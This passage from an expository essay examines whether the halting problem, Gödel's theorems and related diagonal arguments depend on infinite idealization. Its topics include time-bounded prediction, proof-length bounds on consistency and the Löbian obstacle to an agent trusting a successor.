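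The result is a false belief rather than a contradiction, but it is closely connected to Yablo's list. Suppose the agents have perfect foresight instead of proofs, and each presses the button exactly when no later agent will. If we replace "presses" with "is true", this is the rule for Yablo's list, so the agents cannot all behave consistently. Agents that rely on proofs can, because a proof that somebody will press the button does not guarantee that somebody will. The forum post *Waterfall Truth Predicates* also compares the theories behind the procrastination paradox to Yablo's construction.

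### The same button with a deadline

Now suppose that the button works for only N days, and that the program always presses it on day N if nobody has done so before. Every earlier agent can see this in the source code, so it can prove, without trusting anyone's proofs, that somebody will press the button. Each of them therefore does nothing, and the agent on day N presses it. With N = 3, the first two agents do nothing and the third presses the button, which matches the values untrue, untrue and true in Yablo's list of three sentences.

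The last agent might instead search for a proof like all the others. Its search will fail if its theory proves only true statements, because there is no later day for anyone to press the button. But the earlier agents would have to prove that the search will fail, and an agent that cannot do this presses the button early. In either case, someone presses the button by day N.

So the agents' belief is now true, and they achieve their goal. "Never" is an artifact, since it holds for no finite N. The wait can still be long. With a deadline of ten days it is nine days, but with a deadline of 10,000 days it is more than 27 years. This is the fourth outcome, in which something impossible becomes possible but demanding, although here the wait grows only in proportion to N.

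Waiting has no downside in this example, because the agent doesn't care when the press comes and nothing can go wrong in the meantime. The table shows how likely the agent is to last until the final day if it instead has a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking down each night, and its model of the world leaves this out.

| Deadline | Chance that the agent lasts until the final day |
|---|---|
| 10 days | 99.1 per cent |
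| 1,000 days | 36.8 per cent |
| 10,000 days | about 1 in 22,000 |

An agent that knew about the breakdowns could not prove that somebody would press the button later, so it would press on the first day. A slight preference for pressing early has the same effect. If each day of delay reduces the value of a press by 0.1 per cent, pressing today is worth 1 and pressing later is worth at most 0.999. The long delay therefore depends on a further idealization, that the agent does not care at all when the button is pressed and is certain that nothing will interfere. Fallenstein and Soares also give less weight to later times in one of their partial solutions.

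A deadline doesn't help when agents rely on one another in a circle. The forum post *Vingean Reflection* discusses an agent that acts only if it can prove that the action is safe. To save work, it would like to imitate a copy of itself that has already made the same decision. A reply describes a case in which a reliable predictor tells the agent which action it is about to take. The agent knows that it takes only safe actions, so it concludes that the action is safe and takes it. The prediction comes true, but nobody has checked that the action is safe, and the same reasoning would have led the agent to take any other action the predictor named.

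This example involves one agent and one decision. The reply suggests requiring that, for every decision, some particular version of the agent has done the checking. The post now adds a similar condition, that the copy must have decided for itself or the chain of imitation must end with one that did. An endless line of agents that each rely on the next fails this condition, and so does a pair of agents that rely on each other.

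## The diagonal argument in finite tables and under time limits

Premise 4 of the argument from idealization is right about Yablo's list, which stops being paradoxical as soon as it has a last sentence. The main objection to the premise is that the halting problem and Gödel's theorems do not depend on infinity in this way. They rest on the diagonal argument, which constructs something that differs from the n-th item of a list at the n-th place and so cannot be on the list. This construction deals with the items one at a time and does not require the list to be infinite.

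### Four rows of four digits

The mathematician Georg Cantor used the argument to show that some infinite sets are larger than others, which is probably why people associate it with infinity. But it works just as well on a small table:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | **1** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 1 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

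The diagonal, in bold, is 1110. Flipping every digit gives 0001. This differs from row 1 in the first digit, row 2 in the second, row 3 in the third and row 4 in the fourth, so it is not in the table.

The same steps work for any table with n rows and n columns. So no list of n rows can contain every string of n binary digits, and 2^n, the number of such strings, is greater than n for every n. Four rows cover a quarter of the 16 possible strings, ten rows cover about 1 per cent of 1,024, and a hundred rows cover about one in 10^28. Even the smallest tables omit some strings, and the share they omit increases as the table grows.

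The table can also represent a small village, with a 1 wherever the villager in that row shaves the villager in that column. Villagers 1, 2 and 3 shave themselves, and villager 4 doesn't. A barber who shaves exactly those villagers who don't shave themselves would need the row 0001, and nobody in the village has it. Giving that row to villager 4 doesn't help, because he would then shave himself and the barber's row would have to be 0000. No village of any size can have such a barber among its residents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bertrand Russell stated the general principle in 1903, that for any collection of objects, no relation between them can match every property they might have with one of the objects.

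### Lawvere's theorem

In 1969 the mathematician F. William Lawvere showed that many self-referential paradoxes and incompleteness theorems follow from one theorem. He used category theory, an abstract language for mathematical structures. Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* restates the theorem with ordinary sets and functions.

Let T be any set. Its members label both the rows and the columns of a table, and f(x, t) is the value in column x of row t. The values come from a set Y, and α is a function from Y to Y. The theorem is that if α has no fixed point, the function g(x) = α(f(x, x)) is not a row of the table.

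To prove this, suppose that g were row t. Then its value in column t would be f(t, t). But g is defined to have the value α(f(t, t)) there. So f(t, t) would be a fixed point of α, and α has none.

In Cantor's table, Y is {0, 1} and α swaps the two digits. The proof works for T of any size, so it covers both finite and infinite tables. Yanofsky also proves a more general version that doesn't require the diagonal, only a change to at least one entry in every row. In the table above, for example, the other diagonal is 1010 from left to right, and flipping its digits gives 0101, which is also missing. But the argument needs at least as many columns as rows, since a table with 4 columns and 16 rows can contain every string.

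The theorem also needs Y to have at least two values, because if there were only one, α would have to map it to itself. Adding a third value doesn't prevent the paradox. If sentences can be true, false or meaningless, α can turn "true" into "false" and the other two into "true". This rule has no fixed point, so "This sentence is false or meaningless" is as paradoxical as the original liar.

Yanofsky concludes that "there are really no paradoxes", only limitations. A contradiction arises only for someone who assumes that g is in the table.

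Four rows cannot contain all sixteen strings, so a missing row in the finite table is not a problem. It becomes one only when there is reason to think that the row must be present. Suppose the rows are all possible programs and the columns all possible inputs. If a program could compute every entry of this table, another program could compute g, so g would have to be a row. A finite list of programs need not include g, because the program that computes it might be too long or too slow to be on the list. Whether the halting problem has a serious bounded version therefore depends on how much longer or slower that program has to be.

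### A program that defies its predictor

Let P be a program that predicts the output of other programs. It receives the text of a program that outputs either 0 or 1, and it has at most t steps to predict which. We can build a program D that works as follows:

1. D obtains its own text, as a quine does.
2. It runs P on that text and counts P's steps.
3. If P predicts 1 within t steps, D outputs 0. If P predicts 0, D outputs 1.
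4. If P has made no prediction after t steps, D stops waiting and outputs 0.

D always stops, so it has a definite output for P to predict. If P predicts 0 or 1 within t steps, D outputs the other value. If P takes longer, it has exceeded its budget. So P fails in every case, whether it works by simulation, by searching for proofs or by guessing. The construction is finite, since D takes about t steps, plus the time needed to obtain its own text and count steps, and its text is roughly twice as long as P's.

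The diagonal argument doesn't rule out P if P has to predict only programs of up to n characters. P could then be a list of all the answers, and D, which has to contain P, would be too long to be one of those programs. But such a list soon becomes impossible to store as n grows. With 50 different characters, there are about 10^34 texts of 20 characters, and even the second of the two quines described earlier is longer than 20 characters.

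The argument provides one program that P gets wrong, but P may still be right about all the programs that anyone actually wants to predict. D also needs the predictor's instructions to compute the prediction and do the opposite.

### The time hierarchy theorem

D makes one particular predictor wrong. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved a more general result, the time hierarchy theorem, in which a single program gives a different answer from every sufficiently faster program on at least one input. A slightly later version shows that, for a time limit f(n) on inputs of length n, some yes-or-no problem can be solved in time proportional to f(n) log f(n) but not in time that grows more slowly than f(n).

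The proof again uses the diagonal of a table whose rows are programs and whose columns are inputs. The new program takes a text x of length n, treats it as a program, and runs that program on x for f(n) steps. If it gets an answer in time, it gives the opposite one. Suppose a much faster program E solved the same problem. We can add characters that have no effect to E's text, making it long enough that E finishes on it within f(n) steps. On this text the new program gives the opposite answer to E, so E does not solve the problem.

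The factor log f(n) accounts for the extra time needed to run another program while counting its steps. It is small. If f(n) is n² and the input has 1,000 digits, f(n) is a million and its base-2 logarithm is about 20. For some models of computation that are closer to real computers than Turing machines are, a constant factor is enough.

The theorem requires that a program be able to keep track of the limit f(n) while it runs. All ordinary limits, such as n² or 2^n, meet this condition. Without it, the theorem can fail. Logicians have constructed strange limits f for which programs allowed 2^f(n) steps solve exactly the same problems as programs allowed f(n) steps.

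*Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (2025) explains that researchers know time hierarchy theorems for ordinary programs and for programs that guess, but not for programs that use random numbers and must give the right answer with high probability on every input. No algorithm can recognize which programs meet this requirement, even under a time limit, so it is unclear how to list them all and contradict each one with a program that also meets the requirement. A theorem does exist for a variant in which the program receives one extra bit of advice.

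For ordinary programs, though, a diagonal argument with explicit limits works at every scale. This is the second of the four possible outcomes, in which the result does not depend on infinity.

### Will it stop in time?

The halting problem itself changes more when we add a time limit. In principle, it is easy to decide whether a program will stop within t steps, because we can run it for that long. At a billion steps a second, a trillion steps take about 17 minutes.

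A limit on memory has a similar effect. A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states. If it is still running after 2^m steps, it has been in some state twice. Since the same state always leads to the same next state, it will never stop. People who consider the halting problem irrelevant to real computers often rely on this fact. But 2^m grows very quickly with m. A memory of 89 bits, enough for eleven characters of text, has more states than a computer could have gone through at a billion a second since the Big Bang.

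The diagonal argument shows that no general method for deciding whether a program stops within a time limit is much faster than running the program. Suppose that a program H always answers this question correctly. For any number of steps t, we can build a program D that runs H on D's own text and t. If H answers "it stops within t steps", D waits until t steps have passed before stopping. If H answers "it doesn't", D stops at once. H can be right only by answering "it doesn't" after so long that t steps have already passed. H therefore needs at least t steps for this question, minus a set-up time that depends on H's length and only slightly on t. This is an example of the fourth outcome, in which a task that is impossible without a limit becomes possible but slow with one.

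Limits on memory are harder to analyse, but there has been recent progress. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025) proves that deciding whether a program of at most k symbols stops without using more than k cells of memory takes time that grows at least almost as fast as n², where n is the input's length. The proof relies on the paper's main result, that any Turing machine that runs for t steps has an equivalent that needs only about √(t log t) cells. If a program could answer the question in time n^1.9, its equivalent would need only a little more than n^0.95 cells. A contrarian program could then run this equivalent within k cells and do the opposite of its answer. The n² bound is still far below the exponential time that running the program can take.

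### A machine with 215 states

The unlimited question, by contrast, can have an answer that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove, even for a very small program. Almost all of mathematics can be derived from the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF. By Gödel's second theorem, if ZF is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. We can build a Turing machine that checks every possible proof in ZF and stops if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF cannot prove that it does.

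The smallest known machine whose behaviour ZF cannot settle has 215 states, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*. Vladimir Reshetnikov found it on 21 October 2026. The first explicit machine of this kind, which Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson published in 2016, had 7,910 states. The record was 432 in August 2025, then fell four times in eleven days in October 2026, the last three times with the help of AI. The machines got smaller partly because researchers chose simpler theories that are consistent if and only if set theory is. The theory behind the 230-state machine, which held the record for two days, seems to need only one pattern of axioms, as theHigherGeometer (2026) remarked on the social network Mathstodon.

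Mathematicians have settled the behaviour of every machine with up to five states, so the smallest machine whose behaviour cannot be settled in ZF has between 6 and 215 states. Aaronson has conjectured that it has at most 20.

A machine with 215 states and two symbols has 430 instructions. Each specifies a symbol, a direction and a next state, for which ten bits are enough, so the whole machine fits into about 540 bytes. The obstacle is therefore the question of whether the machine ever stops, rather than the program's size or complexity. For any particular number of steps, ZF can prove whether the machine stops by then, because the proof can list what the machine does at each step. But ZF cannot settle the question for all numbers of steps at once.

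BusyBeaverWiki also mentions an observation by Oscar Cunningham that connects the two kinds of question. If we knew the longest run of any 215-state machine that eventually stops, running this machine for that long would show whether ZF is consistent. A finite calculation would settle a question that ZF cannot, but ZF alone cannot prove how long the calculation has to be.

### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

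In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel asked what becomes of these results when proofs have a limited length. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) reproduces the letter in translation. Gödel considered a machine that decides whether a given formula of first-order logic has a proof of n symbols. Such a machine is easy to build, because it can try every text of that length. Let φ(n) be the number of steps that the best possible machine needs for the hardest formula. Gödel asked how fast φ(n) grows.

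If it grew only in proportion to n, or even to n², Gödel thought the consequences would be "of the greatest importance". Mathematicians could choose an n so large that a longer proof would be of no use to them, and leave all yes-or-no questions to the machine. They would only have to choose the axioms. The undecidability of logic, which Turing and Alonzo Church had proved twenty years earlier, would still hold but would hardly matter in practice.

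Gödel stated without proof that φ(n) is at least k·n for some constant k, and Buss published a proof in 1995. No ordinary Turing machine can answer the question in time that grows more slowly than n, and even a machine allowed to guess needs at least about n/log n steps.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a machine M is faster than this, and let F be a formula that expresses "M does not accept this formula within δn steps", where δ is a small constant. If M accepts F in that time, F is false and has no proof, so M is wrong. If M doesn't accept F in that time, F is true. Buss shows that F then has a proof of at most n symbols, so M is wrong again. The difficult part is describing δn steps of a machine in only n symbols. Buss divides the machine's tapes into short blocks and records only what happens when the machine moves from one block to another.

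Gödel's unprovable sentence also has a bounded version. Yanofsky describes an example by the logician Rohit Parikh, "This sentence has no proof of fewer than n symbols". By the same reasoning as for Gödel's sentence, a consistent system such as Peano arithmetic has no proof that short, so the sentence is true. But the system can prove it at greater length, by checking that none of the texts with fewer than n symbols is a proof of it.

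If n is 10^100, nobody could write down a proof of Parikh's sentence, since it would have at least 10^100 symbols. Yet the system has a short proof that such a proof exists. If the sentence had no proof at all, it would be true, and then checking the shorter texts would yield a proof. So Gödel's impossibility also becomes a cost. (Similar sentences give lower bounds on how long a system's proofs of its own consistency must be, up to a given length of proof.)

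### Between n and exhaustive search

The lower bound k·n is very weak. With 50 symbols there are about 10^170 texts of length 100, far too many to try, but the theorem only guarantees that the best method takes at least k·100 steps. Gödel saw this too, and suspected that generalizing the proof that logic is undecidable could give no better bound.

Buss doubts that φ(n) grows as slowly as Gödel hoped, because mathematics seems difficult for both people and computers, even when they work together. His doubt is reasonable, but this evidence for it is not strong. In 2026 AI systems found proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for decades, so human difficulty is a poor measure of how hard a proof is to find. But φ(n) depends on the hardest formula of each length, so success with some famous ones is little evidence of how fast it grows.

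Exhaustive search is not the best method for problems of this general kind. If a machine can check a guess in t steps, trying all the guesses can take 2^(ct) steps, for some constant c. Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, prove that 2^(ct/√log t) steps are always enough, with a possibly different c. They build on algorithms by OpenAI and Anthropic for 3-SAT, a standard search problem. Those algorithms refuted the widely held assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Strassle and Subercaseaux divide the guessing machine's run into short stretches, try every pattern in which the machine could move between regions of its memory, and turn each stretch into a condition that the new algorithms can handle.

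The improvement is large in theory but has little practical effect. For t = 1,000,000, √log t is about 4.5, so if c were 1 in both formulas, the number of steps would fall from 2^1,000,000 to about 2^224,000. That is still far more than the n or n² steps in Gödel's letter, a bound that would imply that P equals NP.

The same paper helps to explain why diagonal arguments give such weak bounds. Theorists sometimes imagine that all programs can consult an "oracle", which instantly answers questions of a certain type. A diagonal argument usually still works in this setting, because it only runs other programs and reverses their answers, which it can do whether or not they consult an oracle. But Strassle and Subercaseaux point out that their theorem is false for some oracles, so an argument that works with every oracle can neither prove nor refute it. The answers to many questions about how much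 computation a search needs also depend on the oracle, so the diagonal argument shows that some computation is unavoidable but often doesn't show how much.

### A somewhat larger machine succeeds

People who blame infinity for the paradoxes have a good reply. No amount of time is enough to solve the halting problem, whereas the bounded results apply only to machines within a given time limit. A predictor with t steps fails on D, but a second predictor with somewhat more time can run D to the end and report its output. For every bounded question there is a machine that answers it, and by the time hierarchy theorem the extra time it needs is little more than a factor of log f(n). On this view, a deep impossibility becomes, in the finite case, the unremarkable fact that a computer sometimes needs to be faster than the one it is predicting.

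Much of this is right. Absolute unsolvability disappears, and anyone who studies programs much smaller than their own computer can often ignore the limits that remain. For example, a phone can determine everything a pocket calculator will do in the next minute.

But a predictor's advantage over D never lasts if D can also be given more steps. Suppose that counting steps doubles D's running time and that a predictor simulates other programs at a tenth of their normal speed. A predictor with a million steps fails on a D that runs for 2 million. A predictor with 20 million steps can predict that D, but fails on a new one that runs for 40 million. The tenth predictor in this series needs about 5 × 10^17 steps, which take 16 years at a billion steps a second, and it fails on a D that takes 32 years.

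The reply is weakest when the predictor and the predicted program have equal resources. D always needs slightly more time than P, so if all agents have exactly T steps, the argument doesn't exclude a predictor that uses all T. But if counting doubles the running time, as before, the argument does exclude a predictor that uses less than about half of T, because another agent then has enough time to run the predictor and do the opposite. An agent usually wants a prediction early enough to act on it, but among agents with equal budgets, none can reliably predict all the others and still have most of its time left.

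Equals can still sometimes predict one another. Two copies of FairBot do so when each has the other's source code. The argument guarantees failure only against an opponent that does the opposite of what is predicted, and many opponents have no reason to do that.

An agent that predicts itself has no larger machine to use. If it becomes ten times as fast, so does the program it has to predict. Suppose the agent predicts whether it will turn left or right, then turns the other way. Its prediction is wrong however much time and memory it has, and it needs no extra time to run a separate predictor, because the predictor is already part of it. If the agent instead turns the way it predicted, either prediction is right. The result depends on whether the rule that leads from prediction to action has a fixed point, not on the agent's speed or memory.

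## Proving one's own consistency with limited means

An agent that predicts its own actions cannot turn to a larger machine, and a formal system is similarly limited when it is used to prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system T with enough arithmetic cannot prove Con(T), the sentence "T proves no contradiction". Con(T) covers proofs of every length, but no one will ever derive a contradiction that takes 10^100 symbols. A finite reasoner could therefore settle for the bounded version Con_T(n), "T proves no contradiction in n symbols or fewer".

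A consistent T proves Con_T(n) for every n, because there are only finitely many texts of up to n symbols, and a proof in T can check each one and verify that it is not a proof of 0 = 1. So the strict impossibility disappears once proof length is limited, as the argument from idealization predicts. But the number of texts grows exponentially with n (Freund and Pakhomov 2017, *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*), so nobody could write down such a proof even for n = 100.

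Whether Gödel's theorem has a finite version therefore depends on the length of the shortest proof of Con_T(n). The logician Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that this proof has at least n^ε symbols, where ε is a positive constant that depends on T. He also asked whether T has proofs of polynomial length, meaning at most n^c symbols for some fixed c. Pavel Pudlák showed in 1986 that it does. His handbook chapter *The Lengths of Proofs* (1998) includes proofs of both bounds.

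### Why the proof cannot be very short

The lower bound uses Rohit Parikh's bounded version of Gödel's sentence. Let D_n be the sentence "I have no proof in T of at most n symbols". Pudlák (2017), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, describes the method as Gödel's original proof adapted to the finite setting. The argument has four steps.

1. Suppose D_n had a proof of at most n symbols. T could check that proof symbol by symbol and so prove "D_n has a proof of at most n symbols". Writing out the check takes more room than the proof itself, but at most about n^k symbols for some fixed k. Since D_n is the denial of this statement, T would have a proof of a contradiction with about n^k symbols.
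2. If T is consistent, then, every proof of D_n has more than n symbols.
3. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1, so it proves "if Con_T(n^k), then D_n". This proof is very short, because n appears in it only as a numeral, and a numeral needs only as many symbols as n has digits.
4. A proof of Con_T(n^k) followed by the proof from step 3 is a proof of D_n. By step 2 it has more than n symbols, so the proof of Con_T(n^k) must account for nearly all of them.

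If k is 2, for example, a proof of consistency up to a million symbols needs about a thousand symbols. A shorter check in step 1 gives a stronger bound. In 1987 Pudlák found a much shorter check and raised the bound to the order of n/(log n)². This stronger bound applies to systems with a rule that lets a proof name an object after showing that it exists.

### Why it need not be very long

T has proofs of polynomial length, although the analogy with Gödel's theorem would lead one to expect none. They exist because a single proof can cover all the texts together instead of one at a time. The axioms are true and the rules lead only from truths to truths, so every line of every proof is true. Since 0 = 1 is false, it is not a line of any proof.

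To apply this argument to proofs of every length, T would have to define truth for all its sentences, which Tarski's theorem rules out by way of the liar paradox. But a proof of n symbols contains only formulas of at most n symbols, and T can define truth for formulas up to any given complexity, though the definition gets longer as the complexity increases. Pudlák showed that the lengths of the definition and of the proofs that it works grow only polynomially with n.

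For theories with finitely many axioms, Pudlák later reduced the length to the order of n. A contradiction provable in n symbols also has a proof whose formulas are nested only about √n deep, and handling truth for formulas of depth d takes about d² symbols, so the total is about n. The polynomial bound also covers Peano arithmetic and ZF, which have infinitely many axioms.

The table compares the methods for a language with 50 symbols. It ignores constant factors, which depend on the formal system.

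| n | Texts to check one by one | Lower bound, n/(log₂ n)² | Upper bound, n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^170 | 2 | 100 |
| 1 million | 10^1,700,000 | 2,500 | 1 million |
| 10^12 | 10^(1.7 × 10^12) | 6 × 10^8 | 10^12 |
| 10^100 | 10^(1.7 × 10^100) | 9 × 10^94 | 10^100 |

The impossibility has become a cost, which is the fourth outcome, and the cost is surprisingly low. To rule out a contradiction in all the proofs of up to n symbols, T needs a proof about as long as a single one of them. (These figures count symbols. If we count lines instead, the polynomial upper bound still holds, but Buss lists the corresponding lower bound as an open problem.)

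### Large numbers with short names

The name "10^100" has only a few characters, so Con_T(10^100) is a short sentence. But its proof needs something like 10^95 symbols, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. For n this large, Con_T(n) is therefore unprovable in practice, even though a proof exists in principle.

The lower bound also implies Gödel's theorem. Suppose that T proved Con(T) in a million symbols. T could then prove Con_T(n) for any particular n by substitution, which adds only about as many symbols as n has digits. For n = 10^100, the whole proof would have little more than a million symbols, but the lower bound requires about 10^95. So T does not prove Con(T). Pudlák concedes that nobody would naturally prove Gödel's theorem this way. But the derivation counts heavily against calling the theorem an artifact of infinite idealization, since it follows from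 facts about proofs of limited length.

Adding Con(T) to T as an axiom makes these proofs much shorter. The theory T + Con(T) proves Con_T(n) with a number of symbols proportional to the number of digits in n. A stronger theory can shorten the proofs even if it proves nothing new about its original subject. Gödel–Bernays set theory, for example, adds "classes" to ZF with the axiom of choice, but the two prove exactly the same sentences about sets. Let t(m) be a tower of m twos, so that t(3) is 2^(2^2), or 16, and t(5) has 19,729 digits. Pudlák proves that Gödel–Bernays set theory needs only polynomially many symbols in m to show that ZF has no contradiction of up to t(m) symbols, while any ZF proof of the same statement has at least t(m)^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0.

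A finite reasoner could even work with an inconsistent theory, if every proof of a contradiction is too long to write down. Parikh studied such theories in 1971. Pudlák describes a version that adds the word "small" to arithmetic, with three axioms: 0 is small, if x is small then so is x + 1, and a tower of 2^100 twos is not small. These axioms contradict each other, because counting up from 0 eventually reaches the tower. Lemmas make the derivation much shorter than counting, but still too long to write down. So Con_T(n) is true for this theory at every proof length n that anyone could reach, although Con(T) is false.

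### Trusting a successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a practical form of the problem in 2013. An agent takes an action only if it can prove in a theory T that the action is safe, and it is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same T. To approve the successor without knowing what it will do, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor proves safe is safe, which means proving □p → p for every sentence p of the form "this action is safe". By Löb's theorem, T proves □p → p only if it proves p, so the agent would have to find in advance every proof its successor will need. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. The agent could give its successor a weaker theory, but then each generation could prove less than the last.

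Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, finds that the obstacle also arises outside arithmetic, in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, when agents can think about self-referential sentences. The most common logic of belief assumes that agents believe the logical consequences of their beliefs, know what they believe, and never believe a contradiction. Löb's theorem then applies to belief, so an agent that believes it is consistent will also believe a contradiction. Ahrenbach avoids this by weakening the assumptions.

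Limiting the length of proofs is another remedy. T proves □_n p → p for every sentence p and every n. If p has a proof of at most n symbols, T proves p, and the conditional follows. If p has no such proof, T can prove this by checking every text of at most n symbols, and the conditional holds because □_n p is false. Pudlák's method again avoids the exhaustive check. Its argument that every line of a short proof is true also covers the last line, p, so for sentences of up to n symbols T has a proof of the conditional whose length is polynomial in n. The general bound cannot be much lower than the one for Con_T(n), because the conditional is equivalent to Con_T(n) when p is "0 = 1".

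Suppose that the proof an agent needs in order to trust a successor's proofs of up to n symbols has length proportional to n, as in the best case for Con_T(n). If we ignore constant factors, an agent that can write proofs of 10^12 symbols can then trust a successor's proofs up to that length. By the lower bound, no other method would extend its trust beyond about 2.6 × 10^15 symbols. So by this method an agent can approve a successor about as powerful as itself, but not one that uses proofs a million times as long.

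This trust may wear out over several generations. Suppose that it takes 10n symbols to justify trust in proofs of up to n symbols. The first agent trusts its successor's proofs up to 10^12 symbols. When the successor wants to build the next agent, its own justification has to fit within that limit, so it covers proofs of only 10^11 symbols. After eleven such steps the limit is ten symbols. The known bounds do not show that this loss is unavoidable, because n/(log n)² is smaller than n and leaves room for a justification shorter than the proofs it covers. For an agent that expects a long line of successors, closing this technical gap between the bounds would matter a good deal. (Critch's theorem about agents with a limit on proof length applies when one very short proof establishes □_n p → p.)

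### A successor with a stronger theory

The agent might prefer a successor with a better theory, such as T + Con(T). T can still prove, by checking every text of up to n symbols, that the successor's theory has no contradiction of that length. Pudlák asked in 1986 whether T can prove this in a number of symbols polynomial in n, and conjectures that it cannot. The general conjecture is that if T proves Con(S), then S has no polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n).

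Pudlák thinks this conjecture, if proved, will have the best claim to be the finite version of Gödel's theorem. We would learn little from a theory's proof of its own consistency, because we would have to trust the theory before trusting the proof. The important consequence of Gödel's theorem is that no theory can prove the consistency of all other consistent theories, and the conjecture extends this to proofs of limited length.

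One consideration in its favour is that short proofs of bounded consistency can be chained together. If R has polynomial-length proofs of Con_S(n), and S has them of Con_T(n), then R has them of Con_T(n). So if every theory had short proofs of the bounded consistency of the theory one step stronger, it would also have them for theories two steps or a hundred steps stronger.

A proof of the conjecture would also settle one of the largest open questions in computer science. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. For example, you can show that Facebook has 300 users who are all friends with each other by listing them. The class coNP contains the problems in which every "no" has such a certificate. Nobody knows a general way to certify briefly that no such group of 300 exists, and most researchers believe that NP and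 coNP differ. If they do, NP also differs from P, the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, because a quick method for finding the answer would certify a "no" as well as a "yes".

Con_T(n) has the same structure as the claim that there is no such group. If it is false, a proof of a contradiction in T, at most n symbols long, is a certificate of that. If NP and coNP were equal, true statements of this kind would also have short certificates. Pudlák shows that we could then build a single theory S whose axioms include such statements together with their certificates. S would have polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n) for every consistent T, so the conjecture would be false. The conjecture therefore implies that NP and coNP differ, and proving it is at least as hard as proving P ≠ NP.

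However, a theory can have short proofs of the bounded consistency of a slightly stronger theory. Freund and Pakhomov show this for Peano arithmetic and the stronger theory made by adding "slow consistency", a sentence that Sy-David Friedman, Michael Rathjen and Andreas Weiermann introduced in 2013. Peano arithmetic is the union of fragments 1, 2, 3 and so on, which permit induction for more and more complex formulas. Con(PA), the sentence that Peano arithmetic is consistent, amounts to "every fragment is consistent". Slow consistency is the sentence "fragment x is consistent whenever F(x) exists", where F is an extremely fast-growing function.

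The definition of F starts from the function n + 1, and each later function applies the one before it n + 1 times. For n = 3, the first three functions give 4, 7 and 63. The fourth applies the third four times, and after three applications the result has more than 10^20 digits. F comes after infinitely many functions of this kind. F has a value for every x, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove this, so it cannot derive Con(PA) from slow consistency. It cannot prove slow consistency either.

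Adding slow consistency to Peano arithmetic therefore gives a stronger theory, and Freund and Pakhomov prove that Peano arithmetic has polynomial-length proofs of that theory's bounded consistency. Their result does not refute Pudlák's conjecture, because adding slow consistency is such a small step. The step has to be repeated ε₀ times to reach Con(PA), where ε₀ is an ordinal larger than the first infinite ordinal ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Freund and Pakhomov also show that the central theorem in their proof becomes false if ordinary consistency replaces slow consistency.

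### How close is a proof that P and NP differ?

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP differ, which is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The proofs concern the permanent of a square table, which is the same sum of products as the determinant but without the minus signs. Circuits of additions and multiplications can compute the determinant in polynomially many steps, but the proofs show that they cannot do this for the permanent. According to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), both proofs appear to compress the computation and then finish with a diagonal argument. Diagonal arguments often give only weak bounds on the number of steps a computation needs, but here one helped to produce a bound above every polynomial.

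P versus NP was still open in early December. Aaronson put the probability that they differ at 96 per cent, after first putting it at 97 and then lowering it to 95 when the new 3-SAT algorithms refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that Aaronson wrote a day later of feeling that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, doubts that anyone, human or machine, will find a proof in his lifetime, since it has to exclude every possible efficient algorithm and there are no good approaches.

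Pudlák's conjecture is stronger than P ≠ NP, so a proof of P ≠ NP would leave it open. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is another reason for caution, because in 2017 Pudlák mentioned that hypothesis as an example of how researchers make progress by assuming more than P ≠ NP, and proposed treating the new conjectures similarly. They remain plausible, but they deserve less confidence than P ≠ NP.

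### Arithmetic without guaranteed products

Some systems prove their own consistency with no limit on the length of proofs. The computer scientist Dan Willard began publishing on them in 1993, and they are among the best evidence for the view that Gödel's theorem depends on an idealization. Willard's systems drop the assumption of ordinary arithmetic that any two numbers have a product. Their basic operations include subtraction and division, so "3 times 4 is 12" becomes "12 divided by 4 is 3". The systems can prove facts about particular products, but not that every two numbers have one. An eight-digit pocket calculator is similarly limited, since it can't display the ten-digit product of 99,999 × 99,999.

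Products matter here because they grow quickly. Doubling 2 thirty times gives a number with 32 binary digits, while squaring it thirty times gives one with more than a billion. A proof's code number has about as many digits as the proof has symbols, up to a constant factor. With multiplication, a short argument can therefore guarantee that there are numbers large enough to code much longer proofs. Gödel's second theorem relies on this because the system has to prove facts about proofs longer than the ones it started from, as in the first step of the lower bound. With addition alone, the guaranteed numbers grow too slowly for this.

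Willard adds a self-referential axiom stating that no contradiction follows from the other axioms together with this one. Adding such an axiom to Peano arithmetic makes it inconsistent, because the new theory proves its own consistency and Gödel's second theorem applies to it. But Willard showed that his systems stay consistent if ordinary arithmetic is consistent. They can also include translations of every theorem of Peano arithmetic stating that all numbers have some property a computer can check for each one.

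These systems assume their own consistency instead of deriving it, but a derivation would be no more convincing to someone who doubted the axioms. Their achievement is that they can make this assumption without becoming inconsistent.

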